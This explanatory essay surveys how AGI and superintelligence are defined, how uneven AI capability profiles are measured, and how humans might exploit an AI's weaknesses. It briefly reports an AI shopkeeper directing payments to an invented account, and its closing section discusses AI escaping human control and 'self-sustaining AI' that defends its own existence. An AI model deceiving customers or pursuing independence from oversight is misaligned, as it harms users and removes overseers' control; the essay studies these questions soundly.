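# Capability gaps between the first AGI and the first superintelligence, and whether humans could exploit them

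## What counts as AGI, as superintelligence and as a gap in ability

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across the whole range of mental work. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means a system far more capable than people across that range. Both terms compare AI systems with people, which is awkward because their strengths and weaknesses differ. A system may solve competition mathematics problems but not remember what a user told it last week. The first AGI will probably be uneven in some similar way, with weaknesses that people might find and exploit, whereas most people picture a superintelligence as having none.

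How far that picture holds depends partly on how its terms are defined, and the definitions have always varied. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. It has had no agreed definition since. *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human's online essay on AI policy, mentions leaked documents in which a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that earns OpenAI $100 billion.

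### Where researchers set the bar

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence must be superhuman in virtually every domain of human activity. It must also reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as work in an entire specialised research field, who spend ten years on a single problem, and it should finish at least ten times sooner than they do. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because with unlimited tools they could build a superintelligence and hand it the problem, so no machine could ever count as better than people.

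The lower bar compares a machine with one ordinary person and the upper bar compares it with an organisation, which leaves a wide range between them. A system that matched experts at everything without surpassing them at anything would fall in that range. Genewein and colleagues don't name such a system, but they grant that it would arguably already be a kind of superintelligence.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks general systems as Emerging (equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Exceptional (the 99th) and Superhuman (better than every human). Genewein and colleagues equate their AGI with the Competent level, but the match is loose. The 2023 scale compares a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so for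 writing English it counts only people fluent in English. This matters for a skill like programming, which most adults lack. A system could match the median adult while barely being able to program, but to match the median programmer it would have to do work that people pay for. The top levels differ too, since "Superhuman" on the 2023 scale means better than any individual, which is much easier than outperforming a research field.

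A third standard, proposed by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), is that a system should match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score ten abilities drawn from the psychology of human intelligence testing, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing new long-term memories, retrieving old ones, vision, hearing and speed. A score of 100% is AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Newer models have since replaced both, but their results still illustrate a capability profile, which is a system's level in each of a list of abilities, measured against people. A capability gap is an ability in which the system is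 much weaker than the rest of its profile would suggest, usually at or below human level.

### One profile and three verdicts

The table below shows an invented system's five abilities in standard deviations, a measure of how widely human scores spread around their average. The last column assumes that those scores follow a bell curve.

| Ability | Standard deviations from the human average | People who would do better |
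|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +6 | about 1 in a billion |
| Coding | +5 | about 1 in 3.5 million |
| Persuasion | +1 | about 16% |
| Visual reasoning | −1 | about 84% |
| Long-term memory | −2 | about 98% |

Whether this system is an AGI depends on the test. It easily passes a test of its average score, since the mean of the five numbers is +1.8. It also passes a "most tasks" test, since it beats the average person at three of the five abilities. It fails a floor test, which counts only the weakest ability (the capability floor), because its lowest score is −2.

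Each test allows different gaps. Under the average test, strengths in mathematics and coding can make up for almost any weakness. Memory could fall to −11, which in practice means no memory at all, before the mean fell to the human average. Limiting how much a strength counts does not fix this. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) suggest capping scores at three standard deviations either way when computing a jaggedness index, a single number for how uneven a profile is. With that cap, the invented system still averages +0.8, and it would average +0.6 with no memory.

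The most-tasks test doesn't measure the size of a deficit, so a system could pass with two of the five abilities missing. The result also depends on how the abilities are divided. If long-term memory were split into three abilities, each at −2, the same system would beat people at only three of seven and fail.

Burnell and colleagues propose a careful version of the floor test. It compares a system with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education on ten mental faculties, including attention, learning, reasoning and social cognition. A system below the sample's median on even one faculty has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten will probably do well in many. Google DeepMind's 2023 ladder of levels requires a minimum level on most tasks but not the rest, while its 2026 paper on jaggedness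 describes AGI as a floor across all skills. A system like the one in the table would count as AGI under one of these definitions but not the other.

The average and the floor are in fact members of one family of formulas, as Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out. For *n* abilities with scores *s* between 0 and 100, the generalised mean is

$$M_p = \left(\frac{s_1^{\,p} + s_2^{\,p} + \dots + s_n^{\,p}}{n}\right)^{1/p}$$

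At *p* = 1, this formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores reduce the result more, and as *p* heads towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied the formula to the GPT-5 profile of Hendrycks and colleagues, which he gives as 58% by ordinary average. The result drops to 16% at *p* = 0 (the geometric mean) and to zero at *p* = −1. His own measure, which averages the results from *p* = −1 to *p* = 1, comes to 24%. The exact figures are somewhat fragile, because a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero, and Fourati gets 16% only by replacing zeros with a tiny constant. The score clearly falls, though, and nearly all of the fall comes from the single zero in memory storage.

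Fourati objects to averages because they assume that strength in one ability can make up for the absence of another. He does not recommend scoring a system only by its weakest ability either, because that score shows no progress until the weakest ability improves. The well-educated-adult standard falls between the two. It caps each ability at 100%, so extra skill in mathematics beyond that cap does not raise the total, and a total of 100% requires full marks on every ability, as a weakest-ability test would. Below 100%, it works like an average, and a system could score 90% with one ability wholly absent.

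The gaps in the "first AGI" therefore depend on how AGI is defined. If the test is average performance, or performance on most tasks, the first AGI may have a worse memory than 98% of people. Under the floor test, it has no ability below the human median, though half of humanity may still beat it at its weakest ability. *Keep the Future Human* reserves "full" AGI for a system at or above top expert level in essentially all cognitive tasks, so hardly any gaps are left by the time the label applies. People who disagree about whether the first AGI will have weaknesses humans could exploit may only be using different tests.

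### Why "human-level" is no resting point

Suppose the invented system improves enough to pass the floor test, which requires its visual reasoning to rise by one standard deviation and its memory by two. Suppose also, implausibly, that nothing else improves in the meantime. Its profile is now +6, +5, +1, 0 and 0, with a mean of +2.4. When its memory finally equals an ordinary person's, it is already a better mathematician than all but a handful of people alive. It never resembled an ordinary person along the way, because its strongest abilities passed the human level long before its weakest reached it.

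Genewein and colleagues argue that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. They also think it unlikely that AI would level off near human intelligence, at least if one counts groups of AI systems working together. Unlike people, an AI system can use more computing power to think faster, run many exact copies of itself and pass on what one copy has learned to the rest.

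Most humans would fail the floor test, which makes it a strange measure of human level. If ten abilities were independent, about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities are correlated to some extent, but even if every pair correlated at 0.5, the figure would be only about one in eleven.

*Human ≠ AGI* (2020) goes further, claiming that the difference in capability between people and AGI is far greater than the difference between AGI and superintelligence. It argues that any one person masters only a few domains, while a machine could in principle do everything that all people can do. That may be right for an AGI that combines every human skill, but it looks wrong under the thresholds in *From AGI to ASI*, where AGI matches the median person and superintelligence outdoes a whole research field. A one-in-a-billion mathematician has not necessarily outdone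 ten years of work by tens of thousands of mathematicians. The absence of a resting point in the capability profile also leaves open how many years the remaining progress to superintelligence would take.

### From Moravec's paradox to the jagged frontier

People noticed that machines' abilities were uneven long before anyone expected AGI soon. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that high-level reasoning takes a computer relatively little computation, while the low-level perception that any small child manages takes a great deal. Morris and colleagues start their history of the idea with this paradox, then turn to GPT-3, the 2020 language model, which handled complex language tasks from a few examples but was unreliable at simple arithmetic. This weakness was different from the one Moravec described, since computers are normally reliable at arithmetic.

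The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 management consultants and GPT-4. They described a "jagged technological frontier" because the AI helped a lot with some realistic tasks but did harm on others that, according to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), appeared similar. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that on tasks inside the frontier, consultants with the AI worked 23% to 28% faster and produced work of about 40% higher quality than the control group. On the task outside it, they were still faster, but their recommendations were correct 19 percentage points less often, even though evaluators thought they were better.

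Human abilities are also uneven, so Morris and colleagues call a system smooth when its strengths and weaknesses follow the human pattern, and jagged only to the extent that they depart from it. A gap in this sense is measured relative to people.

### Three questions to keep apart

A low score in a profile may not be exploitable. The hypothetical system's poor memory helps an opponent only if the contest depends on memory and the system has no database to consult. Exploitability is how much an opponent can gain by targeting a system's weaknesses. A system may do very well against ordinary opponents but badly against one who has studied it.

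Most definitions of superintelligence leave open whether it would have such gaps. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, define it as AI vastly better than humans at "nearly all" cognitive tasks. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers "virtually all domains of interest", and gives the example of a hypothetical superintelligence that falls short of superhuman performance in three domains out of twenty. Under either definition, a superintelligence could still have a weakness. Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last, but they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacks.

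How long people could exploit a gap also depends on how quickly AGI leads to superintelligence. Even if every gap closes along the way, one could stay open for days or decades. Forecasts of this transition are hard to compare because they use different milestones for its start and end. How long a gap lasts doesn't determine whether humans can exploit it. A superintelligence might keep a weakness that no human can reach, while an early AGI might have one that anybody could use, but only for about a week.

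## How uneven AI systems are, and whether their gaps are closing

In late 2024 the best language models got about half the questions right on GPQA, a set of PhD-level questions designed so that a web search won't answer them, but they struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. Toner's *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* pairs this with an experiment in which Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, ran a small shop for the company's staff. Claude decided what to sell, set the prices and chatted with customers, but it showed little interest when someone offered $100 for drinks that cost $15, and it sometimes told customers to send money to an account it had made up.

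Anyone can collect stories like these about almost any model, so they can't show whether AI systems are becoming less uneven. Showing that requires measuring the same abilities in successive models.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

The jaggedness index that Morris and colleagues propose starts with a system's score on each task. To put different tasks on one scale, they express each score as a distance from the human average, in standard deviations. They then clip the result at a limit *C*. If *C* is 3, a score of +7 counts as +3 and a score of −7 counts as −3. The index *J* is the standard deviation of the clipped scores. For a model that scores *x* on task *i*, where people average *μ* with a standard deviation of *σ*, the formulas are

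$$z_i = \max\left(-C,\ \min\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right) \qquad J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z_i-\bar{z}\right)^2}$$

A system that is two standard deviations better than people at everything has a *J* of 0, as does one that is two standard deviations worse at everything. The highest possible value is *C*, for a system at the upper limit on half its tasks and at the lower limit on the rest.

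Morris and colleagues work through an example with two Google models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question mathematics contest on which their human comparison group averages 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles on which people average 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points.

| Model | AIME 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 correct (+1.99) | 41% (−1.02) | 1.50 |
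| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 correct (+2.29) | 75% (+0.47) | 0.91 |

When there are only two tasks, *J* is half the difference between their scores. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than its predecessor on both tests, but it gained far more on the puzzles, which brought its two scores closer together. On this evidence, Google's models became less uneven.

Two tasks are far too few to establish a trend, though, and adding a third could reverse it. If the third task were remembering a conversation from last week, and both models scored −3, the index would rise from 2.05 to 2.19. The scoring also limits what the index can show. A perfect mathematics paper earns only +2.50, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor could not have improved much on its score. A model that answered every question on both tests correctly would still have a *J* of 0.47, because a perfect score on the puzzles earns only +1.57. The comparison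 groups differ too, since the mathematics score compares the models with experts and the puzzle score compares them with people in general. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would look much better at mathematics and therefore more jagged. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, and leave measuring real models to later research.

Clipping causes a different problem, which grows as systems improve. Take the invented system from the previous section, whose five abilities stood at +6, +5, +1, −1 and −2, and raise all five by the same amount:

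| Gain on every ability | Standard deviation without clipping | *J* with *C* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.19 | 2.04 |
| +2 | 3.19 | 1.26 |
| +5 | 3.19 | 0 |

The profile keeps the same shape throughout, with its weakest ability eight standard deviations below its strongest, yet the index falls to zero once every ability has passed the limit. Any system more than three standard deviations above people on every task will therefore score as perfectly even, and on the stricter definitions that includes every superintelligence. A falling *J* could mean that gaps are closing, or only that all the abilities are rising past the limit.

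Clipping makes sense because a system's score on a task that no person can do may be infinite, and one such score would swamp all the rest. It also does little harm if the question is whether an unaided person could do better than the system, since hardly anyone could outperform a system at +3. But it prevents *J* from measuring whether a superintelligence is uneven by its own standards. The looser definitions of superintelligence, which require it to surpass people at "nearly all" tasks, allow for an exception that would affect *J*. A system at +3 or above on nineteen tasks and at −3 on the twentieth would have a *J* of 1.31, so it would count as more jagged than Gemini 3 Pro.

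### Ten abilities in two models

The AGI scores of Hendrycks and colleagues cover much more ground, with up to 10 points for each of ten abilities.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | +1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | +4 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | +6 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 0 |
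| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | +4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 | +6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **+30** |

Seven abilities improved and three, including memory storage, did not change. Both models retrieved ideas fluently but scored zero for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Both were quick at reading, writing and arithmetic, but scored zero on the other seven tests of speed, which include reacting to an image and moving a mouse pointer.

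GPT-5 was also more uneven than GPT-4. The standard deviation of the ten scores rose from 2.7 points to 3.1, because some abilities went from low marks to full marks while memory storage stayed at zero. The real increase was probably larger, since the 10-point cap hides how far GPT-5 exceeds an educated adult in mathematics. The Gemini example showed the opposite trend. Neither result is conclusive, but this one is better evidence because it covers ten abilities rather than two.

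Scores for newer models would help, but as of August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. Fourati applied his own measure, which penalises unevenness, to 17 benchmark scores for four other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, and found imbalances in their scores too.

The ten scores are too coarse to show some of the gaps that were narrowing. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reviews the weak abilities one at a time. Khoja also helped produce the AGI scores. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests memory for one's position in a space, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, both below human performance. Progress was much poorer on IntPhys 2, which asks whether the events in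 a video are physically possible. The best models did only slightly better than chance.

Khoja and Hiscott also found reason to think that one apparent gap in reasoning is largely a gap in visual perception. Most people beat the models on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a visual intelligence test, but the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher, and beat most people, when they read a description of each problem instead of looking at it. Similarly, models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing the logic.

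Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage is the only gap that needs a breakthrough. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model could reach 95% with only half marks for memory.

### ARC-AGI-3, from under 1% to 99.9%

Models improved much faster on ARC-AGI-3, the latest of two successors to the ARC-AGI puzzles, than on any of Khoja and Hiscott's tests. It consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game. When the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the tests, released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). The best, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.50%.

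Six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's model, and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. They preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense the record when it gets long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

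| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning matters a great deal under the Standard harness, though oddly a little reasoning was worse than none, and it hardly matters with the adapter. Astra did far better with its memory intact and its reasoning effort set to "none" than with maximum effort and only its own notes. This suggests that its main weakness under the Standard harness was losing track of what it had already worked out. The adapter also roughly halved the amount of text Astra processed on games it solved both with and without the adapter, as one would expect if it no longer had to work things out twice.

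OpenAI had already seen the same effect in an older model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with the two settings on.

Software around a model can fill a gap in the model's own abilities, and sometimes the model can write that software itself. When ARC Prize tested Astra in another harness, one that let it run code, Astra built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go.

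According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers have pointed out that the 99.9% score depended on an adapter that rival developers cannot use. This is a fair objection when comparing companies, and ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like comparison. The objection matters less to someone looking for a weakness to exploit, because they would face the model together with its software. The adapter also cannot explain most of the progress since March, because Astra reached 62.7% without it.

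But the adapter fills only a small part of the memory gap. It helps a model remember what happened earlier in the same game, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' memory tests measure whether a model can learn something today and still use it next week. ARC-AGI-3 is also a narrow test. Its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that even a model able to solve the games would need many more moves than a person. Instead, Astra with the adapter used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median among people who completed the level, so it excluded anyone who gave up.

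Another way to cover a model's weakness is to use a different model. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, breaks down the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmarks into one scale. Astra leads overall with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scores 170 in mathematics, but in software engineering it scores 164 and Fable 5.1 scores 167. Someone with access to both models would have a more even system than either company sells.

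### Succeeding half the time

A model's average score also doesn't show how dependable it is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR estimates its success rate falls to 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the rate falls to 80%.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum comments, gives METR's estimates of GPT-5's time horizon as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. The tasks GPT-5 can complete 80% of the time are less than a fifth as long as those it can complete half the time. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes and 20 minutes. From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by about half and the 80% horizon by only a quarter. Two models and rounded figures can't establish a trend, but they show that the headline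 50% horizon can grow faster than the 80% horizon.

The ratio between the two horizons also gives some evidence about jaggedness. If a model had the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work, whatever the task, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length, and its 50% horizon would be about 3.1 times its 80% horizon (ln 0.5 divided by ln 0.8). GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon. We would expect a ratio this high if tasks of the same length differed greatly in difficulty for the model. Failures on some short tasks would lower the 80% horizon, and successes on some long ones would raise the 50% horizon. There are other possible explanations, since a model may also catch its own mistakes, but the ratio is consistent with a jagged frontier within the tasks that METR uses.

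The length of task a system can complete falls quickly as the required reliability rises. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve, on which every halving of a task's length adds the same amount to the log-odds of success. GPT-5 needed about 2.5 halvings to get from 50% to 80%, and on the same curve it would need about 8 to reach 99%, at a task length of roughly 30 seconds. That figure should not be taken literally, because a few faulty tasks in the test set would ruin any estimate at 99%. Still, it shows how a system that can do hours of skilled work could be too unreliable to do a simple errand unsupervised.

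GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models can do far longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's results from November 2026 and warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's new test set includes longer tasks and some where success is a matter of judgment.

### Work without an answer key

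The models did badly on those judgment tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them, drawing on a report in MIT Technology Review. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did this worse than people. Meanwhile, the models kept improving exponentially on tasks that a computer can check.

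Tests on ordinary office work gave a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though they included the top two models on Epoch's own capabilities index. The tasks were of a particular kind and came from one small employer, but the result is evidence against the idea that a model with a top benchmark score has no serious gaps.

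But a pass-or-fail standard can make a small gap look large. *The Shape of AI*, an article in the newsletter One Useful Thing, describes a study in which researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update twelve Cochrane reviews, which are detailed surveys of medical evidence. With good prompting and support, the model did in two days what would normally take about twelve years of work, and it was more accurate than human reviewers. But it couldn't open supplementary files or email scientists to ask for unpublished data. These limits accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but a person still had to deal with them. The model would therefore have failed a test of whether it could do the whole job alone, though giving it an email account might quickly change that result.

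Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmarks exaggerate AI's abilities, using data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The length of real research tasks that models could complete with 80% success inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than one would predict by extending METR's chart. Naam thinks that benchmark tasks are too tidy, because a computer has to be able to mark them, and that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing.

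Naam's data are valuable because they come from work that people actually wanted done, but they have a bias of their own. Staff may give better models harder or vaguer jobs, so the success rate could stay flat even as the models improve. Without a fixed set of jobs, nobody can tell how much of the slow growth in the success rate reflects slow improvement in the models. Naam also has little data from Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest.

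A closed gap may also reopen. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, from late November 2026, Zvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what a user wants, a difficulty he had thought models were past. This is one reviewer's impression, supported by mostly negative reactions from other users, and no test has measured the problem. If he is right, a company can reopen an old gap while improving a model in other ways.

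### How benchmarks choose their failures

People who build a new benchmark look for tasks that current models fail, since a test that every model passes can't distinguish between them. ARC Prize openly says it wants its benchmarks to measure what still separates AI from AGI, and it is already planning the next one. A new benchmark therefore almost always reveals a gap. After the launch, the score has far more room to rise than to fall, and companies know which weakness to work on, so the gap seems to close very fast.

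Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses. Each year researchers publish benchmarks for ten of them, and developers fix those ten within the year. If no new weaknesses appear, the model has none left after ten years. If each year's changes to the model introduce ten new ones, it always has 100. In both cases, each year's ten benchmarks would show low scores at launch and high scores a year later, so someone who looked only at the scores couldn't tell the cases apart until researchers ran out of weaknesses to publish.

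This makes the ARC-AGI-3 record less informative than it looks. It shows that one gap, common to every leading model, mostly closed within six months of the benchmark's publication. It doesn't show how many other gaps remain, or how quickly a gap closes when nobody has built a benchmark for it. Similarly, the models' failure on METR's judgment tasks doesn't show that they fail at judgment in general. METR added these tasks partly because its older ones no longer challenged the best models.

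A fairer test would score every new model on a full list of abilities drawn up without looking at what AI gets wrong. The ten abilities used by Hendrycks and colleagues come closest to such a list, since they derive from a century of research on human intelligence. Most of the gaps narrowed between 2023 and 2025, but the score for memory storage stayed at zero and the profile as a whole became more uneven. These results cover only two models, both now well behind the best.

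Even that list omits some abilities, because psychologists designed intelligence tests to find differences between people and had little reason to test what almost everybody can do. For example, no such test checks whether a shopkeeper knows the shop's bank account number.

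## When a gap in ability can be exploited

Whether a gap in ability can be exploited depends on what someone else can do with it. An AI shopkeeper that makes up bank account numbers will lose some of its customers' payments, but a thief can't collect the money without owning an account the AI happens to invent. If the AI instead paid anyone who claimed to be the landlord, a thief could send it a new demand every month. The made-up numbers may cost the shop more, but only the gullibility is useful to an opponent. For simple contests, game theory has an exact measure of how exploitable a player is.

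### What an opponent can gain

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins, the other loses. Every such game has a value, which is the average result when both sides play as well as possible. Davis, Burch and Bowling (2014), in *Using Response Functions to Measure Strategy Strength*, define a strategy's exploitability as what a best-responding opponent, one who plays the perfect counter to it, gains beyond that value. If *u*(*σ*, *τ*) is a player's average payoff from using strategy *σ* against an opponent who uses *τ*, and *v* is the game's value to that player, then

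$$\text{exploit}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with a point for a win and minus a point for a loss, the value is zero. Suppose a player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. An opponent who always makes the same choice would do as follows:

| Opponent always plays | Wins | Draws | Losses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 30% | 40% | 30% | 0 |
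| Paper | 40% | 30% | 30% | +0.1 |
| Scissors | 30% | 30% | 40% | −0.1 |

An opponent can't do better by mixing the three choices than by always playing the best one, so the player's exploitability is 0.1. An opponent who favored scissors would lose to this player on average and might think the player is quite good.

A rock-paper-scissors player who picks each move at random a third of the time has an exploitability of zero, so no opponent can beat them on average. But this strategy also gains no advantage over weak opponents. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out that it only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, although playing paper would win every game.

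Exploiting a weakness is risky. Always playing paper gains 0.1 points per game from the player who favours rock, but it would lose one point per game to anyone who noticed and switched to scissors. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) warns that a full best response can do very badly if the attacker has misjudged the opponent. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) uses a compromise called a restricted response, which is the best strategy against an opponent who plays as predicted with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play anything. At *p* = 0.95, a typical setting, the attacker in this example should play paper two-thirds of the time and rock the rest. This gains 0.067 points per game instead of 0.1, but reduces the worst possible loss from 1 to 0.33. People who hope to beat an AI through a known flaw face the same trade-off, since a plan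 that relies entirely on the flaw will fail if somebody has fixed it.

### Exploitable by whom

The formula assumes an opponent who finds the perfect counter, no matter how well hidden it is. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the highest possible exploitability, though hardly anyone could beat the strong one. Davis and colleagues make the same criticism, citing an experiment with a toy version of poker in which the correlation between a strategy's exploitability and its ranking against other strategies was only 0.15 to 0.30.

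They suggest replacing the perfect opponent with several imperfect ones, from weak to strong. One would not be enough, because a weak opponent may lose to strategies of very different quality and a strong one may beat them all. To apply the idea to people, we can limit the formula to the set *H* of strategies that people can find and carry out:

$$\text{exploit}_H(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau \in H} u(\sigma, \tau)$$

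Suppose the opponent in rock-paper-scissors has injured a hand and can't hold it flat to make paper. The best remaining choice is rock, which breaks even. The player still favours rock as much as before, but this opponent can't profit from it, so the exploitability relative to this opponent is zero. (An AI for which the figure was never above zero, in any contest with people, would be roughly what some writers call efficient relative to humans.)

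Lack of time can have the same effect as lack of ability. Someone who has to discover the bias by watching would need about 200 games for the extra rocks to stand out clearly from chance, at two standard errors above one-third. They would probably miss the bias in a 50-game match.

Tools make *H* larger. If an AI's behaviour is fixed, beating it is a learning problem for a single player, so Timbers and colleagues could train a second program to look for flaws and measure how much training it needed. People can sometimes use the flaws such a program finds. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used less than 14% of a Go program's training compute to find a trick that human experts could copy and that retraining did not remove. But a search like this needs a copy of the AI to practise against, or at least plenty of access to one. A person who meets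 the AI once may have no chance of finding a flaw that a well-funded team with its own copy could find in a month.

Outside games, nobody can calculate *v*, and both sides often gain from dealing with each other. The comparison still makes sense. People exploit a system's weakness only if they get more by targeting it than by dealing with the system normally.

### Inability, predictable error and dependence

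Favouring rock is a predictable error, a weakness that lets an opponent lead a system into a mistake. A system can also have an inability, meaning it needs people to do some task it can't do, or a dependence, meaning it needs chips, power or maintenance that others supply. People exploit these two weaknesses by withholding their help or supplies rather than by tricking the system.

When an AI system can't do a task well, people gain bargaining power if the task is part of something the system is trying to do. *On Jaggedness* (2026) models a job as a chain of steps whose success rates multiply. If a system succeeds 99% of the time at each of nine steps but only 10% of the time at the tenth, it completes the job about 9% of the time. If a person who succeeds 90% of the time does the tenth step instead, the completion rate rises to about 82%. That person could charge a great deal, unless somebody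 else offered to do the step for less.

Morris and colleagues suggest that a system with very uneven abilities may be less likely to escape human control, because it would need people's help to carry out plans that span many fields. That dependence can give people leverage over the system. But Morris and colleagues also warn that a system with superhuman technical skill and little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

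A system may depend on something that its capability profile doesn't show. It could outdo people at every mental task and still stop working if its electricity were cut off. According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the most capable systems rely on chips that one dominant company supplies and another dominant company manufactures, and they run in large data centres that need a lot of power and cooling. If capable AI came to need fewer resources, it would depend less on all of these.

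The dependence would end altogether with what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, she describes it as AI integrated with factories, mines, chip plants and robots, so it could keep growing without any human labour, mental or physical. Hendrycks and colleagues define a similar milestone, "self-sustaining AI", which can also acquire resources and defend its own existence. They think it could arrive before or after AGI, so a system could pass every test of general ability and still depend on people to keep it running.

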